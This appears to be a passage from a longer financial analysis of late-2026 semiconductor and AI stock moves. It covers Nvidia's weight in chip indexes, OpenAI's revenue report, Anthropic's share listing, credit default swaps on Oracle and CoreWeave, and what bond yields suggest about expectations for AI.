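The chip index rose 14.03% that Monday. Headlines linked the jump to Nvidia, and the timing supports them. *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, stock jumps 30% premarket* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, was already up 7.2% before trading opened. But Nvidia's own shares can account for only a small part of the chip index's gain, because

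contribution to the index = weight × change in share price

If a company makes up 6% of a fund, a 20% rise in its shares adds 1.2 percentage points to the fund's return. In early December, Nvidia made up about 17% of the VanEck Semiconductor ETF (SMH) but only about 6% of the iShares Semiconductor ETF (SOXX). Each fund follows its own index, so neither matches the PHLX index exactly. The following rough split for November 23 uses the early December weights and a 31% gain for Nvidia.

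| | Fund's gain | Part from Nvidia | Average gain of the other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMH | 15.0% | 5.3 points | 11.8% |
| SOXX | 13.6% | 1.9 points | 12.5% |

In both funds, the other chip companies rose by about 12% on average, and they accounted for most of the gain even in the fund with the larger holding of Nvidia.

The weights also affect monthly comparisons. In November SMH lost 14.0% and SOXX 12.3%, largely because Nvidia fell 25%. In October SOXX had lost more, 17.1% compared with 14.2% for SMH. A reader might conclude from November alone that investors were most worried about the leading AI chip makers, or the opposite from October alone. Over the two months, the funds lost almost the same amount, 26% for SMH and 27% for SOXX.

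### Why other chip shares rose with Nvidia

The rest of the industry gained 12% on average, so it is unlikely that investors expected Huang's return to help Nvidia by winning back business from its competitors. If they had, competitors' shares should have fallen while suppliers' shares rose.

Suppliers had a plausible reason to gain. *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for "Accounting Issues"* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Elon Musk's remark that many of Nvidia's supply deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract." If so, Huang's departure put some suppliers' orders in doubt and his return made those orders safer. Musk offered no evidence, and an informal deal could matter less to memory makers, who had more demand than they could meet in 2026.

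Nvidia's investments in its customers are another possible link. The company has put billions of dollars into cloud providers and AI start-ups, which buy chips from several companies, and a new chief executive might have stopped that financing. If this explains the rise, then the rise does contain information about AI spending, but it would be a reason for concern as well as relief, because it implies that some demand for chips depended on Nvidia's willingness to finance it.

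Trading could also have produced much of the spillover. Investors who buy a chip fund because of news about Nvidia also buy shares in every other company in it. Leveraged funds add to this effect. By the formula used for July, the triple-leveraged fund SOXL would have had to buy $8.4 billion of exposure at Monday's close for every $10 billion of assets it held on Friday. The next day it would have had to sell $6.7 billion, before counting money that investors added or withdrew.

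On Tuesday the index fell 7.88%, reversing about 64% of Monday's gain in points. Nvidia lost only 5.9%, so it was still about 23% above Friday's close if it ended Monday up 31%. The other companies in the index had gained 12% but were now only 3% or 4% above Friday's close, so the gain that lasted was mostly specific to Nvidia.

This favors the trading explanation over a lasting change in views about AI spending, but Tuesday had bad news too. Analog Devices reported record results but fell 17% after forecasting a lower gross margin. *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* (Choe, 2026) found that much of the rest of the market rose, so the fall was not part of a general sell-off. By November 30, the other chip companies had recovered to about 11% above their November 20 level. A researcher who measured the spillover through November 30 would find that most of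 it had lasted, but the measurement would include four more days of unrelated news.

Ehsan found only two other cases since May 1994 in which the chip index gained at least 10% one day and lost at least 7% the next. They came in March 2020, during the pandemic crash, and in April 2025, when President Trump paused most of his new tariffs. Ehsan thinks the quick reversal in November shows that buyers were less committed than in 2025, when the index lost only half of its gain. Three cases are too few to support that. In all three, prices were already very volatile, and a large daily rise in such periods is weak evidence of renewed confidence.

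### Intel's fall on October 30

Intel's shares had presented a similar puzzle on October 30. Late that morning they were down 28.33%, while the chip index was down just over 7%, according to EconoTimes' *Intel Leads Semiconductor Selloff as Philadelphia Index Falls More Than 7%* (2026). A fall so much larger than the index's suggests that investors were reacting to something about Intel itself. The shares were also unusually vulnerable to disappointing news because they had traded at about 100 times forward earnings in June.

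The fall in Intel's shares alone lowered the index by 1.1 percentage points if Intel's weight was 4%, or by 3.4 points if it was the maximum of 12%. The other companies must therefore have fallen by 4% to 6% on average. Qualcomm lost 11.3%, Arm 10.7% and AMD 9.6%, while Broadcom and Micron lost about 5% each. Qualcomm, Arm and AMD all design general-purpose processors, as Intel does, so investors may have concluded that the whole market for such processors was weaker than they had thought. If they had expected Intel's customers to switch to AMD, AMD's shares should have risen, as they did on the day Huang resigned.

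A weaker market for general-purpose processors would not necessarily be bad news for the AI buildout, which depends more on the specialized chips that Nvidia and Broadcom sell. But the memory maker SanDisk also lost 11%, which does not fit the pattern. Amazon had also missed revenue and profit forecasts the evening before, which gave investors a reason unrelated to Intel to sell chip shares.

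## OpenAI's revenue report and Anthropic's share listing

The chip index climbed back above 10,000 on Thursday, December 3, 2026, and fell 6.4% to 9,362.48 the next day. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below the company's internal target for the fourth quarter. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) also mentions a muted response to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2.

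Annualized revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so $50 billion means about $4.2 billion a month. OpenAI has no listed shares and publishes no quarterly accounts, so the figure is hard to check. According to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026), the Journal's sources were people familiar with the matter. Neither Xinhua nor The Straits Times carried a response from OpenAI.

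### A figure investors already knew

A figure close to $50 billion had been public since October 8, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving it to prospective investors. It was far below the $68 billion that newspapers had printed in August. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, explains that much of the gap arose because the higher figure was gross and included revenue from OpenAI's partners, while the lower one was net. OpenAI also told investors that its annualized revenue had grown 77% in the third quarter.

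| | October 8 | December 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −2.9% | −7.8% |
| AMD | −4% | −8.0% |
| Broadcom | −4% | −7.8% |
| CoreWeave | −8% | −11.8% (early afternoon) |
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.25% | −2.4% |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | −1.5% |

Technology futures rebounded the morning after the October report, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI's $20bn?* (2026). In December, investors learned that growth had stalled and that OpenAI had expected better. Lower growth hurts a share price more than a one-time correction, so a larger fall in December makes sense. But chip shares had also become much more volatile since early October, and the same news can move prices further in a volatile market.

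The missing revenue is too small to explain the chip companies' loss on December 4 directly. If $50 billion was 20% below target, the target was about $62 billion and the shortfall about $12 billion a year. Even if OpenAI would have spent all of that on chips every year forever, and chip makers had no costs, they would lose about $130 billion in value at a required return of 9%. The actual loss was probably more than $600 billion, based on October 22, when the companies in the chip index lost $817 billion as the index fell 6.7% from a higher level. Investors must have drawn a wider conclusion about OpenAI's ability to pay for what it had ordered or about demand for AI in general.

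### Contracts that rest on one customer

Ehsan notes that chip orders depend indirectly on what AI labs earn. OpenAI matters more than most labs because it has promised to buy so much. The table lists its largest deals as OpenAI and its partners announced them in 2025. The totals may have changed since then.

| Partner | OpenAI's commitment | What the partner gives in return, besides the product |
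|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Over $300bn of computing in five years | |
| Microsoft | $250bn of cloud services | Already a large shareholder |
| Amazon | $38bn of cloud services in seven years | |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4bn of computing | |
| Nvidia | Systems using at least 10 gigawatts of power | A planned investment of up to $100bn |
| AMD | Processors using 6 gigawatts | The right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each |
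| Broadcom | Custom chips using 10 gigawatts | |

The four cloud contracts add up to about $610 billion, or twelve years of OpenAI's revenue at November's rate. Oracle's contract averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualized revenue. Oracle has to build and equip the data centers before OpenAI pays to use them, so it bears much of the risk that OpenAI cannot pay. Oracle's shares fell 5.5% on October 8 and reached their lowest level in more than three years on December 4.

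The deals measured in gigawatts are less firm. They depend on OpenAI and its partners finding sites, power and money in stages, and Nvidia's was only a letter of intent. A chip maker's shares can still rise when it announces such a deal, because investors add the expected sales to their forecasts. Investors have reason to lower those forecasts when the customer's revenue stops growing.

A company whose costs exceed its revenue has to raise the difference:

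computing purchases = revenue − other costs + new money from investors and lenders

A hypothetical lab has agreed to buy $80 billion of computing in a year and has $15 billion in other costs. If its revenue is $62 billion, it must raise $33 billion. If its revenue is $50 billion, it must raise $45 billion. A revenue shortfall of about 20% therefore increases the lab's need for outside money by 36%, just when investors have become less willing to provide it.

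### When a supplier finances its customer

Some of that outside money comes from suppliers. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it on the chip maker's processors, which cost $2.5 billion to produce. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and a gross profit of $7.5 billion before any user of AI has paid anything. Its $10 billion has come back, so overall it has spent $2.5 billion in cash on production and received a stake in the lab.

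Commentators call this circular financing. It can be a sensible trade, since the stake may turn out to be worth far more than $2.5 billion. But it makes orders look like final demand when they partly reflect the supplier's own confidence. An investor who values the chip maker at a multiple of its $7.5 billion profit is assuming that the lab will buy more chips with money from somebody other than the chip maker.

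The arrangement also concentrates risk, because if the lab's revenue is lower than expected, the supplier loses future orders and its stake loses value at the same time. Under the AMD deal, the supplier instead gives its own shares to OpenAI, which could sell them to pay for processors. OpenAI receives the shares, up to 160 million, only as it meets purchase targets and AMD's share price passes certain levels. At AMD's closing price on December 4, about $451, all of them would be worth $72 billion. A fall in AMD's share price therefore makes it harder for OpenAI to pay for AMD's products.

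Hyperscalers pay for many of their chips with revenue from advertising, shopping and software, so the evidence above does not show that most chip sales are circular. Estimating the circular share would require knowing how much each lab raised from its suppliers and how it spent that money. Even a lab's accounts would not show exactly what the suppliers' money bought, because money is interchangeable.

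### How much of the fall belongs to the report

Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks* blamed OpenAI for the day's losses, while The Straits Times led with Nvidia. The news site Semafor had reported on Friday morning that Nvidia would probably miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly report with the SEC, though finance chief Colette Kress had said on Tuesday that she expected to file on time. Chief executive Jensen Huang had also faced hostile questions in the Senate on Thursday about Nvidia chips that ended up in China. The US economy had lost 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected it to gain at least 85,000.

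The order of events helps to separate these explanations. The times below are for New York.

| Time on December 4 | Share prices | News |
|---|---|---|
| About 1:30 a.m., close in Tokyo | SoftBank −7%, after a gain of 15% earlier in the day | OpenAI report already out |
| 6:39 a.m. | AMD −6.4% | |
| 8:42 a.m. | Nvidia −4%, CoreWeave and Nebius more than −7% | Jobs figures at 8:30 |
| 10:43 a.m. | AMD −8.6%; Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron nearly −8% | Semafor's report that morning |
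| 4 p.m., close | AMD −8.0%, Nvidia −7.8%, Broadcom −7.8%, Micron −4.5% | |

AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) linked SoftBank's reversal to the revenue report. AMD had taken four-fifths of its loss for the day by 6:39 a.m., judging by the prices in EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026). The jobs figures cannot explain that early loss. They also pushed bond yields down, which should help shares, and homebuilders and retailers rose. AMD's forecast that its revenue would grow more than 80% in 2027 may have disappointed some investors, but it is a weaker explanation for SoftBank's reversal because SoftBank does not sell processors.

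The cause of Nvidia's fall is less clear. 中财网's *OpenAI收入未达标 AI芯片股集体重挫* (2026) attributed Nvidia's 4% loss before the market opened to OpenAI's revenue. The other half of the fall came later, and the filing delay is an obvious possible cause. Yet Broadcom, which had no accounting trouble, closed down by the same percentage as Nvidia. Even if the delay caused the whole second half of Nvidia's fall, it took only about half a percentage point off the chip index, because the index limits Nvidia's weight.

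Friday's prices also reflect, at most, investors' suspicions about why Nvidia delayed its quarterly report. Around midday, Faisal (2026) noted in *Nvidia Shares Slide 8%* that the reason was unknown, and press reports on Nvidia's official notice came after the close. Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026) describes a material weakness in internal controls, because senior managers had not reported relationships as company policy required. Nvidia also said investors should no longer rely on its earlier assessments of those controls or on its auditor's opinion about them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026).

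The pattern of losses was also what one would expect if investors were worried about OpenAI in particular. AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave all have large contracts with OpenAI. Micron, whose memory goes into almost everybody's data centers, lost much less by the close, although it had fallen more than most chip makers in June and July. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) puts Micron's closing loss at 4.47%.

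The revenue report probably set off most of Friday's 6.4% fall. But almost 60% of that loss in points reversed a 3.9% gain on Thursday, and the index rose 1.9% over the whole week. The fall therefore doesn't show that investors thought chip makers were worth 6.4% less than they had a few days before.

### Anthropic's first two weeks on the market

Shares of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, barely fell during Friday's decline. They touched their highest level since their first day of trading and were down 1% in the early afternoon.

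Anthropic listed on November 19, selling shares worth $81.3 billion at $83 each. US indexes hit seven-month lows the same day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

| | Anthropic's share price | Compared with $83 | Chip index at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 19, first trade | $111.50 | +34% | |
| November 19, close | about $97 | +17% | about 9,419 |
| November 24, close | $81.91 | −1% | 8,832.50 |
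| December 3, during trading | $118.86 | +43% | 10,002.29 |
| December 4 | about $120 | +45% | 9,362.48 |

An investor who bought at the first trade had lost 27% by November 24, based on the closing price reported in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026). From the close on November 19 to December 4, Anthropic's shares gained about 24% while the chip index was almost unchanged. Both rose between November 24 and December 3, so they did not simply move in opposite directions. But *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Anthropic missed the rally of November 23, when the chip index gained 14%.

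### Why a lab might gain when its suppliers don't

Customers may be moving from OpenAI to Anthropic. In August, newspapers put OpenAI's gross annualized revenue at $68 billion, close to the $65 billion Anthropic had reported for itself in July. Such a shift would leave total demand for computing roughly the same but change who supplies it. Oracle would lose business, while Google and Amazon, with which Anthropic has its largest contracts, would gain it. This could explain why Oracle's and Anthropic's share prices diverged. It doesn't easily explain a 6.4% fall in an index of 30 chip companies, some of which supply both sides. Broadcom helps design the Google chips that Anthropic uses, yet its shares fell as much as AMD's.

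Labs might also have better prospects than their suppliers. If OpenAI orders less than it planned, data center owners will have spare capacity and may lower their prices, which would raise the margins of every lab that rents computing. Anthropic would benefit only on purchases beyond the $276 billion it already owes. A slower race to develop new models would have a similar effect, because labs could spend less on training while still selling their existing models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just repeated his call for such a slowdown, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). When the same idea came up in September, hyperscaler shares rose and chip shares fell.

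The rally also had more ordinary causes. Analysts began covering the shares that week. Rob Oliver of the investment bank Baird rated them a buy and called the mood about AI "too bearish". *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq 100, which would oblige funds that track the index to buy the shares whatever their managers think of the company.

Investors who wanted to own a leading US AI lab without an advertising or software business attached also had few listed alternatives to Anthropic. OpenAI may list in 2027, and its shares would then compete for the same money.

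### A price set by a small part of the shares

On December 3, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) put Anthropic's market value at $1.57 trillion, which implies about 13.2 billion shares. The offering was for 980 million, or 7.4% of them, so the free float, or the shares available to trade, was probably a small part of the total. Founders, employees and early investors owned most of the rest, and lock-up agreements commonly stop such holders from selling for up to six months after a listing.

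A small float lets a minority of optimists set the price. Suppose some investors think the shares are worth $120 and have $150 billion to spend, while everyone else thinks they are worth $60. The optimists can buy all 980 million shares at $120 for about $118 billion. If all 13.2 billion shares were for sale, the optimists would need almost $1.6 trillion to buy them at $120, so the price would have to fall until the others were willing to buy, even though the company's prospects were the same. Pessimists could correct the price by borrowing shares and selling them, but with a small float there are few to borrow.

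The scarcity of tradable shares also magnifies the effect of purchases on the price. If index funds had to buy 1% of the company, they would need 132 million shares, more than an eighth of those sold in the offering. Expiring lock-ups can push the price down by adding to the supply. If holders were allowed to sell another 10% of the company, the number of tradable shares would more than double. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, names insider sales and expiring lock-ups as a test of whether the price will hold. Traders know the expiry dates in advance and may sell before them, so the price may fall early.

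Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, quotes an analyst who called the drop "the real price discovery". Nine days later the shares were about 45% higher. The company's long-run prospects are unlikely to have changed that much in nine days, so both prices probably depended heavily on who happened to be buying. A rise or fall that lasts after the lock-ups end will be better evidence of what investors think of AI labs.

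### Prices of labs without listed shares

Before a company lists, its best-known price comes from funding rounds, in which investors buy new shares directly from the company. These investors often know more than the public because they see the company's accounts. But a round sets the price on only one date. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a round that valued it at $380 billion. In November the offer price implied a value of about $1.5 trillion, including all the shares that employees and others had a right to receive.

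The terms also inflate the reported valuation. Suppose an investor pays $10 billion for a tenth of a lab, with the right to get the money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Newspapers will report that the lab is worth $100 billion. If the lab later sells for $40 billion, this investor gets $10 billion, while an ordinary holder of a tenth would get much less. Because the investor's price includes this protection, an ordinary share is worth less than the investor paid, and multiplying that price by the total number of shares overstates the lab's value. A supplier may pay an even higher price because its investment also brings in orders.

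Some trading platforms offer futures on companies that have not listed. These prices change every day and let people bet on a fall, which funding rounds do not. With a listed share, trading ties the two prices together:

futures price ≈ share price × (1 + interest until delivery)

If the futures price rises above this level, traders buy the share, sell the contract and keep the difference. This is hard to do when the share isn't traded, so the contract's price can drift far from what anybody would pay for the company. Few people trade such contracts, so a modest purchase can move the price. Prices become more informative shortly before a listing, when traders expect to settle the contracts against a real share price.

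The share prices of listed companies that own stakes in private ones offer another indirect measure. SoftBank's shares went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% in Tokyo, falling about 19% within hours, far faster than any funding round could reflect bad news about OpenAI. But SoftBank also has other investments, and its large debts magnify the effect of changes in the value of what it owns. The earlier gain had little to do with OpenAI's value, and the same may be true of some of the reversal.

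## What bond and credit markets say about the same spending

Oracle's shares fell 7.8% on December 4, 2026, and the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record. Oracle builds data centers for OpenAI largely with borrowed money. Its lenders and shareholders both need to know whether AI customers will pay, but they gain and lose from different outcomes.

### Why lenders and shareholders see different risks

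A lender can at most get the loan back with interest. Shareholders get whatever is left after the company pays its debts, which may be a great deal or nothing. Suppose a cloud company owes $10 billion and can choose between two building plans, each equally likely to succeed or fail.

| | Value of the company if the plan succeeds or fails | Lenders get on average | Shareholders get on average |
|---|---|---|---|
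| Cautious plan | $25bn or $8bn | $9bn | $7.5bn |
| Bold plan | $29bn or $4bn | $7bn | $9.5bn |

The company is worth $16.5 billion on average under both plans, but switching to the bold plan shifts $2 billion of value from the debt to the shares. A rising share price and a falling bond price can therefore reflect the same opinion of the company.

Bond prices alone are a poor measure of default risk because they also move with interest rates. In November 2025 a 30-year Oracle bond traded at 65 cents on the dollar, according to Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025). A completely safe 30-year bond that pays 3.5% a year is worth about 66 cents when investors require 6%, so Oracle's price did not mean investors expected to lose a third of their money. Analysts therefore look at the credit spread, the extra yield that a company's bond pays over a government bond of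 the same maturity.

Credit default swaps offer a similar measure. The buyer of a swap pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. Traders quote the fee in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. At 212 basis points, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt costs $212,000 a year. If sellers only wanted to break even, then

yearly fee ≈ yearly chance of default × share of the debt lost in a default

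Credit default swaps on the AI cloud company CoreWeave cost a record 1,314 basis points on November 25, 2026. If lenders lose 60% in a default, as is commonly assumed, that price implies a 22% chance of default each year, or about 71% over five years. *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026) gives a similar figure. Oracle's swaps cost 385 basis points on December 4, which implies about a 28% chance of default over five years.

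These probabilities are too high as forecasts, because sellers charge for taking the risk as well as for expected losses. If half of Oracle's fee is payment for taking the risk, the five-year chance of default is only about 15%. S&P Global's *What Do Credit Default Swaps in the Technology Sector Signal* (2026) also cautions that wider swap spreads do not imply an imminent default. The joint hypothesis problem applies here too, because nobody can separately observe how likely lenders think a default is and how much they charge for bearing the risk.

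### Oracle and CoreWeave since autumn 2025

The table gives the cost of five-year default swaps in basis points. The figures come from several data providers, so small differences mean little.

| | Oracle | CoreWeave | Share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 80 | 360, later 510 | |
| March 27, 2026 | 198 | | Chip index about to start its record quarter |
| June 11 | below 198 | about 350 more than Oracle | Chip index near its peak |
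| July 17 | 198 | | Oracle down on 18 of 22 trading days to early July |
| Late July | 212 | | Chip index heading for a 21% monthly loss |
| Mid-October | | over 1,000 | CoreWeave down 25% in a week |
| November 25 | 356 | 1,314 | |
| December 4 | 385 | | Oracle −7.8%, CoreWeave −11.8% by early afternoon |

Lenders were worried well before chip shares peaked. The blog Quoth the Raven noted the jump in the price of CoreWeave's credit-default swaps in autumn 2025, and the price of Oracle's more than doubled between November and late March. The chip index then rose by more than 80% in three months. These moves can be consistent, because Oracle buys chips and Micron sells them. Investors could reasonably expect a shortage to enrich memory makers and still think Oracle was borrowing too much. S&P Global noted in March that spreads on general credit indices were near historic lows, so lenders were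 worried about particular technology companies rather than borrowers in general.

BriefGlance's *CoreWeave's $1B Debt Deal Fuels AI Arms Race Amid Financial Scrutiny* (2026) reports that in mid-April CoreWeave's shares were more than 195% above their listing price of $40, yet the company had to pay 9.75% on new notes. Lenders were not especially pessimistic at the time. The Information reported that CoreWeave increased two offerings by a combined $1 billion and sold another $1 billion of bonds a week later without first presenting them to investors. As in the example of the bold plan, a company that might grow enormously or fail would be expected to have both a high share price and a high interest rate.

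The contrast in November is harder to explain this way. *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Stock Surges 18% But Bond Market Tells A Different Story* (Scott, 2026) describes how CoreWeave's shares jumped 18% after its earnings report while its bonds still signaled trouble. Good results should make default less likely as well as increase profits. Shareholders may have welcomed new growth that lenders saw as another reason for the company to borrow. Or the shares, which had fallen heavily, may have rebounded more easily than the bonds.

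Oracle's shares moved first in July, falling for weeks before S&P cut the company's credit rating to BBB−, one step above junk. The cost of default swaps on its debt passed its March record only after the downgrade, on July 17, by a twentieth of a basis point. *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高* (赵, 2026) links the record to the downgrade, Oracle's negative free cash flow and the release of Kimi K3. In October, CoreWeave's shares and debt fell in the same week, so weekly figures don't show which fell first.

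A better test would use daily data to check whether yesterday's change in the share price helps predict today's change in the spread, and whether the reverse is true. Even that test could mislead, because shares in large companies trade every second, while dealers may base a swap quote on only a few trades. Share prices can then seem to move first only because the swap quotes are out of date.

Oracle's rating also creates a risk of forced selling. The company has about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's index of investment-grade corporate debt, more than any other company outside finance. If its rating fell one more step, funds restricted to investment-grade bonds would have to sell them. Some of the rise in Oracle's five-year credit default swaps to 356 basis points, reported in 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026), may reflect fear of those sales rather than of default.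 Oracle's 2031 bonds yielded 8.47% on December 4, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*.

### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, described the financing of AI investment as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank was mainly concerned that the companies and their lenders had become so connected that trouble in one place could spread. Hyperscalers were on course to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies. The wider sector, including chip makers and data center operators, was borrowing more than the British government, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

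Much of what hyperscalers have committed to pay does not appear as debt. A hyperscaler can have a separate company borrow the money and build the data center, then promise to lease it or to cover the lenders' losses. The Bank of England put hyperscalers' debts and such off-balance-sheet commitments at just over $4 trillion. The total covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, and is not an estimate of losses (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). It includes purchases the companies would make anyway if the buildout goes well, but these become a burden if AI revenue disappoints, because the payments are still due.

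According to a summary by the Hong Kong site Now Finance, the Bank judged that share valuations still looked high by some measures despite the recent falls, and that they depended heavily on technology companies earning the AI profits investors expected. The Bank has no private knowledge of those profits and bases its judgment partly on the same prices everybody else sees, but it knows more about who has lent to whom. It found that hedge funds had made recent market moves larger by reducing their borrowing, but that little of the stress had reached other markets. That is somewhat reassuring, since companies in the Nasdaq Composite had lost more than $4 trillion in value the week before. The Bank warned that after a worse shock, investors might have to sell government bonds to cover their losses on shares.

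### How a market fall can slow construction

A company that needs outside money pays more for it when its share price falls or its credit spread widens. CoreWeave's cost of raising money both rose and fell within a year. In November 2025, a subsidiary of Applied Digital, a data center developer, paid 10% to borrow for a project that CoreWeave would use. *CoreWeave's Credit Rebound Drives Cheaper Data Center Funding* (Freitas and Gurumurthy, 2026) reported that the subsidiary raised another $1.59 billion for the same project at 7% in June 2026. The lower rate saves almost $48 million a year on that amount. The Next Web attributed the improvement to large new contracts, including $21 billion from Meta, and to another $2 billion investment by Nvidia.

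By August lenders were more cautious. CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion at 5.5 percentage points over the benchmark rate, one point above the most it had first expected to pay. iTiger's *Escalating Capital Costs in the AI Arms Race* also reported about $9 billion of orders for the loan, so the money was available at that rate. The lenders took an unusual risk because the loan lasts about five years but the customer contracts behind it average about three, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). For the last two years, repayment depends on customers renewing or on CoreWeave finding new ones.

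Bonds that CoreWeave issued in June at a yield of 9.675% were trading at about 15% by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Their yield passed 16% in early November. Owen (2026), in *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*, relays CNBC's explanation that the election had created new political obstacles for data centers. CoreWeave still pays the original rate on those bonds, but the higher yield matters when it has to borrow again.

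The hypothetical $10 billion data center from the first section needed $3.9 billion in annual revenue at a 9% cost of capital. At 16%, it needs $4.6 billion. If it would bring in $4.2 billion a year, it is worth building at the first rate but not at the second, even though nothing about its customers has changed. If the company cancels it, chip makers lose orders, and the earlier fall in their shares looks like a good forecast.

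Refinancing can make a fear of default come true. Suppose a company must replace $10 billion of debt and has $1.2 billion a year left for interest after its other costs. If lenders think it is safe and charge 9%, it can pay the $0.9 billion of annual interest. But if they fear a default and charge 15%, the interest rises to $1.5 billion and the company defaults. CoreWeave's managers reject the comparison with a company in danger. They say its $104 billion of contracted future revenue can cover its debts, but EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026) adds that part of that revenue depends on CoreWeave delivering the computing on time.

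The effect is strongest for companies that spend far more than they earn. In June, analysts expected CoreWeave to invest almost $35 billion in 2026 and spend nearly $26 billion more cash than it took in, according to Bloomberg (2026). That shortfall is about three-quarters of its investment, and if CoreWeave borrowed all of it, each extra percentage point of interest would cost about $260 million a year. Developers such as Applied Digital and labs such as OpenAI are in a similar position. Oracle earns large profits from software, but it invests more than the cash they produce. In December 2025, the Bank of England singled out Oracle's swap spreads and thinner cash flow, The Edge Singapore reported.

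Microsoft can still pay for its buildout from its own cash flow. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have recently spent more than they took in, but their advertising, shopping and cloud businesses bring in enough to keep building at a slower pace without borrowing. Still, Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) noted in July that default swaps on stronger technology companies had also become more expensive. The industry's need for outside money is also growing. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that AI infrastructure would cost $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, with outside investors and lenders providing about half.

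These differences suggest a way to tell whether a market fall predicts a slowdown or causes one. Weaker demand for AI should lead Microsoft to cut its plans along with CoreWeave. If only the companies that rely on lenders cut theirs, borrowing costs are the more likely reason. CoreWeave's planned investment for 2026 is only about 5% of what the four largest hyperscalers planned to spend, so its lenders alone could not stop the buildout.

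### What government bonds might reveal

The Bank of England thinks AI investment may be pushing up real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) around the world, because companies compete with everybody else for savings. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, first posted in 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that long-term real rates should also rise if investors expect AI to transform the economy.

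People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. People who expect AI to kill everybody have little reason to save either. A standard formula for the real interest rate combines the two cases:

real rate = ρ + δ + γ × g − ½ × γ² × σ²

Here ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of an event after which money no longer matters, g is the expected growth of consumption, and σ is the uncertainty about that growth. γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. With γ = 2, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 5% a year adds six percentage points to the real rate. Greater uncertainty lowers the real rate because it gives people a reason to save.

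Share prices are harder to interpret than bond prices because economic growth affects both dividends and the return investors require. If faster growth adds one percentage point to dividend growth and, with γ = 2, two points to the required return, the $100 share in the earlier Gordon example falls to 4/0.05, or $80. The share would lose a fifth of its value even though investors had become more optimistic about the economy. A safe bond's payments are fixed, so its price depends only on the interest rate, regardless of whether the gains from AI go to listed companies, private companies or customers.

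A high real rate would not show whether investors expect abundance or extinction, because higher expected growth (g) and a higher risk of extinction (δ) both raise it. The historical evidence linking growth to real rates is also mixed. Chow and his coauthors find that countries with higher expected and actual growth tend to have higher real rates over the medium term, but earlier studies, many of which used shorter-term rates, found a weak or even negative relationship.

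### Bond yields around 30 model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) measured how US government bond yields respond to news about AI, using 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks later. Yields should rise if releases make investors expect faster growth. For a 20-year bond that makes a single payment at the end, a fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price by about 2%. Yields on inflation-protected bonds, which measure real rates, also fell.

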